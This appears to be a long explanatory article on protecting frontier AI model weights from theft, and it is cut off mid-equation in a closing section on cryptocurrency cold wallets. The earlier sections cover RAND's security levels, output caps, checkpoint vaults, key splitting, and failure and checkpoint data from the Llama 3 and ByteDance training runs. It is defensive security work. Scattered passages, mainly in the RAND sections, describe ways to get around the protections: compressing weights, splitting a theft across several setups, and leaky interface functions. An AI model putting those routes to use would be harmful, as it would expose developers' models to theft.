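# Isolating only part of frontier AI training: weight vaults, final training stages and limits on outgoing data

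## What can be isolated: weights, checkpoints and stages of training

Partial isolation is a way to protect an AI model from theft. The developer disconnects only some of the machines that hold the model from outside networks, or limits how much data those machines can send out, and leaves the rest connected. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Complete isolation would protect them better, but the companies that train them depend on outside data, software, staff and customers at almost every step.

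### Weights and the size of a copy

Isolation is meant to protect the model's weights. RAND, an American policy research organization, uses "weights" in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to mean all the parameters that a model learns in training. They are stored as files of numbers. Inference, or running a trained model to produce outputs, puts text through a fixed sequence of calculations that use those numbers.

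Anyone with a copy of the files can do the same, and the developer's original stays where it was. According to RAND, a thief would need only two other things: computing power for inference and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is the plan of calculations that use the weights, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. Training the same model from scratch costs far more. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that whoever steals a model can also remove its safety training, and that the developer no longer has any say over who uses it or for what.

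The size of the file depends on the number of parameters and the precision at which the developer stores them. One trillion parameters fill 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte (eight bits) each and 2 TB at two bytes each. Mistral Large 4, which the Paris company Mistral released in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters (Maier 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*), and its file takes up 1.1 TB at one byte each. The Chinese company Moonshot gives 2.8 trillion parameters in its model card for *Kimi K3* but stores them at about four bits each, so they fill roughly 1.4 TB. A model whose weights fill 1 TB is therefore a realistic example.

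A thief can also shrink the weights by lowering their precision. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model on local hardware, offers a 378-gigabyte (GB) version that keeps 95 percent of the original's accuracy on the guide's measure, and a 223 GB version that keeps 91 percent. In the same proportion, the 1 TB model would shrink to about 200 GB. An intruder who can run programs where the weights are held might compress them before sending them out, so estimates of how long a theft would take should allow for that factor of five.

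Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. A checkpoint from which training can resume can be several times as large as the weights alone, because it also contains running statistics for each parameter. A thief who only wants to run the model does not need the statistics.

Exfiltration is the unauthorized copying of such files out of the developer's control. Egress is outgoing data, legitimate or not, and an egress limit caps how much can leave in a given time. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world. Data can still cross an air gap on a drive that someone carries in or out, and RAND's catalogue of attack methods includes digital access to air-gapped networks.

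### One model and its copies

The 1 TB model is first pretrained on a very large body of text. Thousands of AI chips hold the weights in memory, usually in pieces spread across many machines, and periodically write checkpoints to storage. These machines need fast links to one another and to the storage. Most of their traffic with the outside is incoming, and consists of program code and the training text. GPT-4's training text came to more than 10 TB, according to rumors that RAND repeats. Little data has to come out, mainly the logs engineers use to follow the run. Pretraining is the easiest stage to run with few outside connections once the data is in place.

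Post-training comes next. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and the training machines then adjust the weights. The machines that generate rollouts need a recent copy of the weights, so there are more full copies at this stage, and new versions keep moving across the network. This stage also needs more connections to other systems. Software-writing tasks need a system to run the software, and web-search tasks need access to the web or to a stored imitation of it.

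Most evaluators don't need direct access to a model's weights, because they can send it tasks and read its answers through an interface. Interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside a model, are an exception. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defense against the most capable states, lists interpretability alongside training, fine-tuning and inference as work that requires direct access to weights.

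Once the model works, the developer's own staff use it, often before anyone else. Servers with a full copy of it then take requests from the company network, and the model's output goes into code repositories and experiments. Staff also use the laptops on that network to read email and browse the web. Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops, which she expected companies to scale back.

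A model is most exposed when it is in public use. Every data center that serves customers holds at least one copy, and its servers continuously answer requests from the internet. A developer may also let other organizations run the model on their own premises, where the protection of the weights depends on their security.

The stages overlap more than this order suggests. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 chips in its own data centers and opened a public preview on October 6. Mistral then continued reinforcement learning for three more weeks. During those weeks, by Mistral's figures, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28 to 41 percent. Mistral later published the weights, so they no longer needed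 guarding. A developer that kept its weights secret would have had to guard two versions during those three weeks, one on internet-facing servers and a better one still in training.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. OC1 is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 is either a group of ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million, or a company insider, who has less money and skill but already has access. OC4 is a standard operation by a leading state agency, with 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million. OC5 is one of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states, with 1,000 people,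 several years, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND also defines five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5. For example, an SL3 system can likely stop OC3 attackers. RAND defines an SL5 system only as one that could plausibly be claimed to stop most OC5 operations.

RAND based the scale on the judgment of about thirty specialists it interviewed, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. A year later, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were completing SL2 and moving into SL3.

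### Why developers do not isolate everything

Thiergart and Tzfati's draft shows roughly what near-complete isolation would require. All development, training and internal use of the protected models would take place behind an air gap. The isolated network may extend to offices in other cities, but every room with access to it must meet the US government's construction rules for rooms that handle classified intelligence. These rules ban wireless devices and allow windows only where a safety code requires them. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and anyone without that clearance needs a constant escort. Data from outside must stay in a physically separate area until it has passed screening for hidden attacks, but Thiergart and Tzfati concede that no screening method yet works against a sophisticated adversary.

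Few companies could work like this and keep pace with their competitors. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the strict division of information usual in US government programs would reduce AI developers' productivity by a prohibitive amount, and that their engineers would not agree to move to the desert to live beside a data center. She left open whether a developer could still offer inference at all at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more hopeful, concluding that purpose-built SL5 facilities for running models are possible with proven technology. But their limited connectivity and fixed software would make them much too inflexible for an ordinary chatbot business, and the recommended uses are national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

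Some of a developer's knowledge would leak despite isolation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect techniques and design know-how, which sit in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and can leak in a single short exchange. Their strictest level of protection includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Weights are easier to contain because they are large and digital, and because most users need only a model's answers, not its files. Weights are also more useful to a thief with modest means, since stolen know-how only helps someone who has the chips, data and engineers to train a model with it. These are good reasons to isolate weights first, but they are weaker against a rival state with large data centers, which could apply a stolen method to every model it trained afterwards.

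### Four partial choices

At any given time, many copies of the 1 TB model are idle, such as old checkpoints, backups and perhaps a finished version awaiting release. A developer can move these into a weight vault, which is offline or nearly offline storage that staff open only for approved transfers. Copies in use for training or inference stay where they are.

Another option is to isolate only the last stages of training. The model would be pretrained on an ordinary, well-guarded network and then moved to a separate cluster for post-training. The rationale is that an unfinished model is worth less to a thief. How much less depends on what post-training adds, and reinforcement learning now makes up a larger share of the work than it did a few years ago. The last stage may also continue after public use begins, as Mistral's three extra weeks show. The isolated cluster would then protect the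 newest version while an earlier one stayed online.

A developer can also isolate only its most capable models. Thiergart and colleagues call these covered models, meaning models that pass capability thresholds the developer sets. Everything else stays on the developer's normal systems. How well this works depends heavily on the threshold and on when models are tested. If the developer learns only after training that a model passes the threshold, copies of it may already be on machines that weren't set up to protect it.

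The remaining option is to keep the connections and limit how much data can leave. A thousand-token answer takes up about 4 kilobytes, so 1 TB equals about 250 million such answers. A limit that leaves ample room for normal work could still make a theft take a long time, since the minimum time is the size of the stolen file divided by the permitted rate. Such a limit could slow theft much more on a research cluster with a few hundred users than on a public service that sends out hundreds of millions of answers a day.

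These measures can be combined. In judging any of them, it helps to ask which routes of theft it closes, which it leaves open, and what work it slows down or prevents. The open routes deserve as much attention as the closed ones, because strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. RAND's catalogue lists 38 methods of attack, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, break-ins and tampered supplies. A single less secure copy of the weights elsewhere in the company is enough to defeat an otherwise thorough system. Delays can lead to such copies, since some engineers who have to wait a day for every checkpoint they need may start to keep a spare one somewhere more convenient.

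## RAND's design for isolated weight storage

Most later designs for isolating weights come from RAND's 2024 report. For each security level, the report gives a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures a developer would need, and each level includes everything from the levels below. The storage rules progress from tracking copies of the weights to using a network with no outside connection. They apply to every machine that holds weights, including those that train or run the model, so a developer that isolates only its idle copies follows only part of the design.

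### Fewer copies in fewer places

At SL2, the developer must encrypt weights and keep them only on servers, never on laptops. Researchers may copy weights to other servers, but the same rules apply to every copy, so the developer must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them. One of RAND's most urgent recommendations is to move all copies onto a few monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this. In 2024, RAND thought developers could carry out most of those most urgent recommendations within about a year.

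At SL3, people can no longer copy the weights freely. The weights stay on dedicated machines in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving the public. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any new full copy, such as one for a new data center, and only about 20 people can make one. Everyone else, including authorized researchers, has to use an interface that makes copying hard.

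RAND suggests three such interfaces. One is a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed. For a public service, the function takes in text and returns text. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, researchers could send inputs through the model, see the final outputs, and send corrections back through it. The review has to be thorough, because functions that look harmless can leak all the weights. For example, if a function returns a single weight, a program could call it a trillion times to collect them all. If a function scores the model by any formula an engineer chooses, the engineer could work out the weights from the scores.

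Another option is a server where researchers can run any program but little data can leave. RAND's example limit is 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, or 10 GB for the 1 TB model. It also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month per researcher, with a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. These examples do not fit together well, because one researcher's quota comes to 12 GB a year, already over the 1 percent limit, and fifty quotas come to 600 GB. Two or three dishonest researchers would still need decades to send out the full 1 TB, but an intruder who controlled all fifty accounts could do it in 20 months.

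Researchers who need complete freedom would work in an isolated room where the computers have no outside connections and security staff make sure that no storage devices go in or out. They could produce unlimited output there, on the assumption that nobody can carry much away on paper or in their heads. RAND considered this promising but expensive and hard to scale, and thought that keeping all electronics out might become more difficult over time. Researchers who depend on popular debugging and interpretability software would probably have to work in a room like this, because that software gives its users full access to the weights.

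An output limit based on the full size of the file would be too loose, because a thief can compress it. Many models are also mixtures of experts, which contain many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token. RAND thought that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file. For the 1 TB model, that would be 100 GB, half the size of a 200 GB compressed copy. If much smaller models become dangerous, output limits may no longer be practical.

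### Protected setups and the 5 percent cap

At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software to enforce the most important rules, because an attacker who takes over a server can turn off a software limit but cannot remotely make a cable faster. Weights may exist only in "protected setups", which are physically separate from everything else except for a few defined connections. A protected setup can be one machine or a whole data center, in which case even the developer's offices count as outside. RAND doubted that standard cloud services could meet these requirements, though a more specialized service might.

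Every connection goes through a simple, dedicated hardware device that passes on requests for inference and, if necessary, training, but cannot run other programs. This leaves an intruder very little to attack. Staff remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines inside and remove or seal their USB ports. Any change to the interface's code must wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a malicious change overnight. To test the isolation, the developer runs software inside the setup that constantly tries to reach the internet.

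RAND also suggests using limited-bandwidth cables to cap total output across all connections at about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, though it says that setting the figure accurately will take more research. For the 1 TB model, the cap would be 50 GB a year, so a full copy would take 20 years to get out. The average rate would be about 13 kilobits per second, roughly a quarter of the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem.

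A 200 GB compressed copy would take four years, and a 100 GB copy would take two. A developer that followed the advice to count only a tenth of the file would set the cap at 1.3 kilobits per second, and the 100 GB copy would then take 20 years. These are minimum times because they assume that the thief has the whole connection and that nobody notices, although SL4 also requires an alert for any communication that does not match a known, legitimate pattern.

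However, the cap seems to apply to each protected setup. If ten setups held the same model, an intruder in all ten could take a different tenth from each and have the full file in two years, or a compressed copy in about five months. To keep the full 20 years, a developer would have to divide one cap among all its setups.

The cap of 50 gigabytes a year allows about 34,000 thousand-token answers a day, or more than 100 each for 300 researchers, but a large public service sends out thousands of times as much. The developer also could not use the capped connection to move the model to another site. RAND's wording covers only "continuous" output, so it seems to allow separately approved transfers, for example on an encrypted drive.

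Drives are also the obvious way for a thief to get around the cap. A 1 TB drive fits in a pocket, and carrying one out of the building avoids the 20-year wait. SL4 therefore bans phones, laptops and drives near the setup, and requires guards and digital systems that prevent any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval.

### The isolated network at SL5

At SL5, all weights not in production use move to a completely isolated network. RAND expected training to take place there too, along with any research that needs direct access to the weights. Data should leave only rarely, encrypted and after several people have reviewed it. Each storage device that carries data out may hold at most a hundredth of the size of the weights, or 10 GB for the 1 TB model. RAND suggests using optical discs. No more than 50 GB in total may leave per month.

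For the 1 TB model, this monthly limit allows twelve times as much output as the SL4 cap:

| Example limit | Output allowed per year | Minimum time for 1 TB | Minimum time for a 200 GB compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1 percent of the weights per year | 10 GB | 100 years | 20 years |
| SL3: 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 20 months | 4 months |
| SL4: 5 percent of the weights per year | 50 GB | 20 years | 4 years |
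| SL5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 4 months |

The SL5 limit is fixed at 50 GB, which equals 5 percent a year only for a 12 TB model, so a developer with a 1 TB model would have good reason to choose a much lower limit. The 50 GB covers everything that leaves, including discs and paper documents, while the SL4 cap still applies to any continuous connection. To steal a compressed copy on discs, a thief would have to get at least 20 of them past the reviewers. The protection therefore depends mostly on how well the reviewers can recognize disguised weights.

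### Copies in production

A completely isolated network cannot serve customers, so RAND makes an exception for the copies of the weights used in production. It proposes keeping them in a new kind of device, modeled on the hardware security modules that store cryptographic keys and use them on request without revealing them. The device would hold the weights in a tamper-proof case, answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, but it would have no function for releasing the weights. Staff would load the model onto the device inside the isolated network, and no other storage containing weights would be allowed to leave.

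In 2024, RAND knew of no such device. It did not resolve how the devices would share work during training or whether a developer could copy a model to more of them when demand rose. The purpose-built facilities it described in 2026 would not suit an ordinary chatbot business either, so a developer with a large public service must keep copies of its model on machines that are easier to attack than an isolated network.

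Leaving one copy of a model outside isolated storage greatly weakens the case for isolating the others, because a thief needs only one copy and can choose the least protected. RAND gives examples from outside AI. Attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment, and a thief stole a laptop onto which a government employee had copied the records of 17.5 million American veterans and service members. An AI developer could make the same mistake with checkpoints left over from training, or with a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete.

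A vault helps less when thieves can also steal the model from somewhere else. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the 1 TB model is on public servers and also in ordinary storage, and that thieves have a 10 percent chance per year of stealing it from each, independently of the other. The chance that the model is stolen in a given year is then 19 percent. A vault that cut the risk to the stored copy to 1 percent would lower the total to about 11 percent. If the stored copy were the only one, the same vault would lower the total from 10 percent to 1 percent.

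Isolated storage is therefore most useful for models that are not running anywhere. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of unreleased models is the real risk to American interests, because those models are the most advanced. But developers use many unreleased models internally, and RAND counts internal use as production. A vault fully protects an unreleased model only from the end of training until staff first use it, unless the developer decides not to use it at all.

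Old checkpoints of a model in public use are usually worse than the public version, so a thief who can reach the servers has little reason to steal them. A rival might still want a checkpoint from before post-training, to train it for other purposes. When a developer retires a model and deletes it from every server, the vault holds the only copies and protects them completely, though by then the model may be worth much less.

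Backups are the easiest copies to isolate because staff rarely need them. The main danger is losing them. At SL5, RAND rules out any way of recovering a lost encryption key, since an attacker could also use the recovery system. A developer that lost both its working copies and its backup key would therefore lose the model.

### Where the limits come from

RAND based the limits on expert judgment and presents the percentages only as examples. It interviewed 32 experts according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen of the 32 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government security specialists, six came from the information security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialized in insider threats.

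The experts rated how feasible each of the 38 attack methods was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. RAND combined their scores and comments into a rough average, ignoring claims that known attacks had disproved. It then generally placed each defense at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the corresponding attack, and revised the lists in further discussions with the experts. Scores like these can help decide whether SL4 needs some defense against remote copying, but not whether the cap should be 5 percent or 0.5 percent.

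The experts also disagreed about whether output limits work. RAND describes a "heated debate" in which some called them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to it. RAND does not report how many were on each side. The two sides may have been thinking of different systems, since a limit that researchers would hardly notice would shut down a public chatbot. The skeptics are right that a limit does nothing against a stolen drive, or when another copy of the model has a faster connection. But the supporters have the stronger case where every copy is behind a limit and the building is well guarded, because sending the weights out would take years and few thieves could stay undetected that long.

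Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said that developers could not protect the weights without cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. RAND's compromise is to give most researchers a restricted interface, so that few need the files themselves. The SL3 benchmark would allow about 100 people to run their own programs on output-limited servers and 50 to work in the isolated room.

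### Whether developers meet these levels

RAND's later reports discuss the industry as a whole and do not grade individual companies. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) note that some developers have made voluntary security commitments, but that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches cast doubt on self-regulation. They studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlined four approaches for AI. The strictest is a law with inspections and government penetration tests. They consider it the most likely to produce defenses against state attackers, but also the most expensive for developers.

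Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework for protecting research know-how builds on the levels for weights. In July 2026, they wrote that most frontier developers "might already" be following the measures in its lower levels. They compared the third level to what security-conscious defense contractors already do, and thought the top two might require government help.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from outside RAND, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, slightly higher than Thiergart's informal 2025 estimate. If the essay is correct, these companies can probably stop criminal groups and most dishonest employees, but they still lack the physically separate setups and hardware caps that RAND considers necessary against state agencies.

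## Which checkpoints can go offline: Meta's Llama 3 training run

Most checkpoints are never used after the training machines save them, so they seem like obvious candidates for a vault. But large training runs fail several times a day, and after a failure the machines need the newest checkpoint within minutes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an unusually full account of one such run at Meta. Meta later published the weights, so it had no reason to lock its checkpoints away, but a developer with secret weights would face the same failures.

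### 466 interruptions in 54 days

Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training). The GPUs work in lockstep, so a single broken one can stop the whole job. Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times, or once every 2.8 hours on average. Meta had planned 47 of these, for example to update firmware. Of the other 419, faulty GPUs caused 148, failures of the GPUs' main memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Automatic systems dealt with nearly all the stops, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times. More than 90 percent of the elapsed time still went to useful training.

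Frequent saving made this possible. Each GPU saved its own piece of the model's state, between 1 MB and 4 GB, to a shared storage system of 7,500 servers. The system held 240,000 TB and could take in 2 TB per second continuously, or 7 TB per second at its peak. Even so, the GPUs all saved at once and briefly used all of its write capacity. After a failure, the machines reloaded the last checkpoint and repeated the work they had done since.

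Meta could not have relied on an offline vault for the checkpoints it needed to recover from failures. The run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days. At that rate, if failures occur at random, the chance of getting through 24 hours without one is about 1 in 2,300. If Meta had kept only one checkpoint a day, in offline storage, the run would have needed about 300 days on average to complete its first day of training.

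MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks for AI hardware, used Meta's figures to estimate how often a run should save. Runs on more chips fail more often, so its target of about 20 checkpoints between failures means saving every 9.3 minutes on 16,000 chips and every 1.5 minutes on 100,000. In practice, intervals vary more than this. Lockwood's *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training* analyzed 931 training jobs on clusters that use his company's storage and found a median interval of 10 minutes. The number of GPUs explained only about 2 percent of the variation, and he concluded that users seem to choose their intervals arbitrarily. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail five training runs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which saved every half hour to every two hours.

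### What a checkpoint contains

The weights are the smaller part of a training checkpoint. The larger part is the optimizer state, which the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight. At every step, the program calculates a gradient *g* for each weight *w*, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. Adam, the most common method, does not apply the gradient directly. It keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and another, *v*, of their squares. Leaving out minor corrections, one step is:

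*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − η*m*/√*v*

Here β₁ and β₂ are fixed numbers slightly below 1, and η sets the size of the step. A run that restarted with the weights but without *m* and *v* would have to rebuild these averages and could become unstable in the meantime.

Developers commonly train with weights stored at two bytes each. The two averages take four bytes each, and the program also keeps a four-byte copy of every weight because many updates are too small to register at two bytes. Each parameter therefore needs 12 bytes of optimizer state and 14 bytes in total, so a checkpoint for a one-trillion-parameter model takes about 14 TB, of which 2 TB are the weights. Lockwood also uses about 14 bytes per parameter, and MLCommons gives 15 TB for a model of this size, with 13.2 TB of optimizer state. A checkpoint also records the position in the training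 data and the state of the random number generators, but these take up little space.

The finished model takes up only 1 TB because it uses one byte per parameter. Its training checkpoints are 14 times as large, but a thief needs only the weights. If the optimizer files include the high-precision copy of the weights, they are as sensitive as the weight files and need the same encryption.

### Recovery from memory

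Since Llama 3, developers have found ways to recover from most failures without reading from storage. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves the state after every step in the ordinary memory of the training machines. Each machine also sends a copy to a partner, chosen so that the two are unlikely to drop out together. Saving this way slowed training by less than 0.9 percent. In a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, up to 97 percent of the time went to productive training.

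For larger clusters, Meta needed a bigger change to how training recovers from failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts the failure rate at that scale at one every 18 minutes. Restarting everything took up to 10 minutes, so only 44 percent of the time was left for training. The new system divides the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops training, and that group then copies the current state directly from a healthy one. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this raised productive time to 80 percent. The cluster still writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour, but needs it only if the whole system has to restart.

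These methods reduce how often a run must write to storage, which leaves fewer files to protect. The newest stored checkpoint still has to stay online, because 100,000 GPUs would sit idle while they waited for it to be retrieved. A vault can also do little to protect a model during training. Meta's design keeps 10 to 20 complete copies in the cluster's memory at all times, and a recovering machine fetches its piece over HTTP, the protocol that web pages use. A developer training the 1 TB model this way would have to ensure that only machines in the run could make such requests.

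### What to keep and what to delete

Saving a checkpoint every 10 minutes while training a trillion-parameter model would produce about 7,800 checkpoints in 54 days. They would take up 109 petabytes, nearly half of Meta's storage system for Llama 3. Developers therefore have to delete most checkpoints, which protects them better than any vault would. Only the checkpoints that somebody may want again need to go in the vault.

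*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping the last three checkpoints and automatically deleting older ones. At its suggested interval of 5 to 10 minutes, these cover half an hour at most, which is enough to recover from a broken GPU but not from problems that take longer to notice. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines that had produced wrong numbers, and some investigations lasted several days. At ByteDance, testing one checkpoint of a large model could take more than four hours. If a test shows that the model has been getting worse, the developer needs a checkpoint from before the problem began.

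A cautious developer might therefore keep the last three checkpoints online, plus one from every six hours of the past week. For the 1 TB model, that is 31 checkpoints, or about 430 TB. Anything older can be deleted or moved to the vault.

Slides from Future of Memory and Storage, a storage industry conference, sort checkpoints by purpose. The latest ones are for recovery, the best ones are for deployment, analysis and fine-tuning, and milestones are kept as a record. Milestones are the natural candidates for a vault, and the best ones can follow once staff have finished with them, which can take a while. Meta averaged several checkpoints from the end of pretraining to make the final pretrained version of Llama 3. The model then went through six rounds of post-training, and in each round the best checkpoint from an earlier round usually generated new training examples. Meta could hardly have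 moved these checkpoints offline before the last round ended.

For the 1 TB model, the vault might hold nine full checkpoints, one from each of eight weeks of pretraining and one from the end. It could also hold the weights alone from six rounds of post-training and from the finished model. At 14 TB per full checkpoint and 2 TB per set of weights, the total is 140 TB. If nobody expects to resume training from the weekly checkpoints, the developer can keep only their weights, which reduces the total to about 44 TB.

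Some developers already sort their checkpoints in a similar way. According to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), ByteDance's checkpoint system moves files from fast drives to slower hard disks once staff have evaluated them and found no problems. This saves money but doesn't make theft harder, because the slower disks are still on the network.

### How a vault could work

A vault should be easy to add files to but hard to retrieve them from, and public-key encryption allows this. The training cluster holds a public key that can only encrypt, while the private key that decrypts stays offline, even when the cluster adds a checkpoint. For each checkpoint, the cluster generates a new random key, encrypts the files with it, and then encrypts that key with the vault's public key. An intruder who later takes over the cluster cannot read checkpoints stored earlier, but one who is already there can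 copy the weights before the cluster encrypts them.

The developer can split the private key into, say, five shares, any three of which can reconstruct it. Five people in different teams would each keep one share on a separate hardware device. A thief would need three shares, because one or two reveal nothing about the key. The developer could lose two shares without losing the model, which matters because RAND's strictest level rules out any other way to recover a lost key. Splitting the key adds little protection if one administrator can reset all five devices, or if staff reconstruct the key on an ordinary laptop.

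Encrypted checkpoints could enter the vault through a one-way link, an optical fiber with a transmitter outside and only a receiver inside. Because the link cannot carry data out, it cannot carry a request to resend a damaged file. The cluster therefore has to send extra data for error correction, and someone inside the vault has to compare the file's checksum, a short value computed from its contents, with the original's. A smaller developer could carry encrypted drives in by hand.

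Taking a checkpoint out of the vault should require approval from two people on different teams, neither of whom made the request. The request would name the checkpoint, the destination machines, the purpose and a date for deleting the copy. Two other employees would then fetch the drive and collect three key shares. The checkpoint should be decrypted only on the destination machines, which should be at least as well protected as the cluster where the model was trained, since otherwise every withdrawal would create an easier target. Staff should also practice restoring a checkpoint a few times a year, because current software may be unable to load a file even if its checksum matches.

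The vault reduces the risk of theft only after the developer deletes the online copies, which can be hard to find. ByteDance's storage normally keeps three copies of each file, but before a restart on a very large cluster, it temporarily makes as many as 128 copies of the files that the most machines will need. Meta (2026) uses spare memory on its GPU machines to hold data that many of them read at the same time, often including model weights. Deleting the original may not immediately remove these copies. It is more reliable to encrypt each online checkpoint with its own key and destroy that key when the checkpoint moves to the vault. Forgotten encrypted copies then become unreadable, but any decrypted copies that researchers have made can still be stolen.

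### Time, media and staff

The hardware for a vault is modest. StorageReview's *Scaling AI Checkpoints* tested Llama checkpoints on a single 61.44 TB solid-state drive. Three such drives would hold the 140 TB above, and six would allow a second set in another building. Mazzie (2026), in *Take a Break*, measured a 60 TB drive writing checkpoints at 5.8 GB per second. His test lasted just over a minute, and a longer transfer might be slower. The table uses his speed for a drive and assumes a one-way link of 10 gigabits per second:

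| What staff move | Size | One drive | One-way link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model at one byte per parameter | 1 TB | 3 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Weights at training precision | 2 TB | 6 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Full training checkpoint | 14 TB | 40 minutes | 3 hours |

Meta's storage system for Llama 3 could have taken in 14 TB in seven seconds at its normal speed. But a three-hour transfer is not much of a burden for a milestone checkpoint that may stay in the vault for a year.

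If staff opened the vault once each working day, a researcher would often wait a day for files that take minutes to copy. If each opening took an hour from seven people (two approvers, two who handle the drives and three who hold key shares), it would add up to seven hours of work a day, or roughly one full-time job. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford that, and the main drawback would be the delay to everyone else's work.

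### Work that brings checkpoints back online

Developers need checkpoints most often for evaluation. Chen and colleagues counted 3,589 evaluations of 19 training runs in 30 days, about six per run per day. These evaluations revealed 156 serious declines in model quality. Because of slow data transfers, training had been continuing on models that were already going wrong, wasting an average of 16,800 GPU-hours per decline. ByteDance's engineers cut this to 4,000. For a run on 10,000 GPUs, a vault that delayed evaluations by a day would waste another 240,000 GPU-hours per decline. Checkpoints should therefore go into the vault only after evaluation.

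Evaluation also creates copies that are easier to steal. ByteDance often tests models in a different data center from the one that trains them, on older and cheaper chips. The evaluation machines collect the scattered pieces of a checkpoint, discard the optimizer state and assemble the weights in a standard format for inference, so a thief would get a model that is ready to run.

Fine-tuning usually starts from a few base models, which the developer can leave online while work on them continues. It is harder to predict when researchers will need an earlier model for comparison, for example to check whether last year's model behaved the same way. The developer could run a large set of standard tests on each model before it enters the vault and save all the answers, which would settle some of these questions without opening the vault. For questions the saved answers don't settle, it could keep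 one or two older models on servers that return only text.

Interpretability researchers need the weight files themselves, and may need many checkpoints at once to study how a behavior developed during training. Eight weekly sets of weights take up 16 TB. Researchers could examine them on isolated machines next to the vault, similar to the closed room that RAND proposed, so that the weights never return to the main network. The vault would then need its own GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, loading one version of this model takes at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

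## Hot and cold storage at cryptocurrency exchanges

Cryptocurrency exchanges, companies that trade cryptocurrency and hold it for customers, have kept most of their coins offline for years, and well-equipped thieves have repeatedly tried to steal them. An exchange has to pay out coins at any hour, but most of them can sit untouched for months. Exchanges therefore keep a small part in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet, and the rest in "cold" wallets, which are not. A weight vault applies the same idea to checkpoints.

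In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from a cold wallet at the exchange Bybit. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest exchange, mainly through its hot wallets. There is no sign that the thieves stole a private key in either case.

### Keys and signatures

A cryptocurrency wallet contains private keys. The coins themselves exist only as entries in a blockchain, a public record that thousands of computers maintain together. Each entry assigns an amount to an address, and whoever has the private key for that address can move the coins.

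In Schnorr signatures, a method that Bitcoin has supported since 2021, the private key is a random whole number *k* that takes up 32 bytes. The wallet multiplies it by *G*, a fixed point on a mathematical curve, to get the public key *K* = *kG*. This takes a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to work back from *K* to *k*. To sign a transaction *m*, the wallet picks a new random number *r* and computes:

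*R* = *rG*

*e* = hash(*R*, *K*, *m*)

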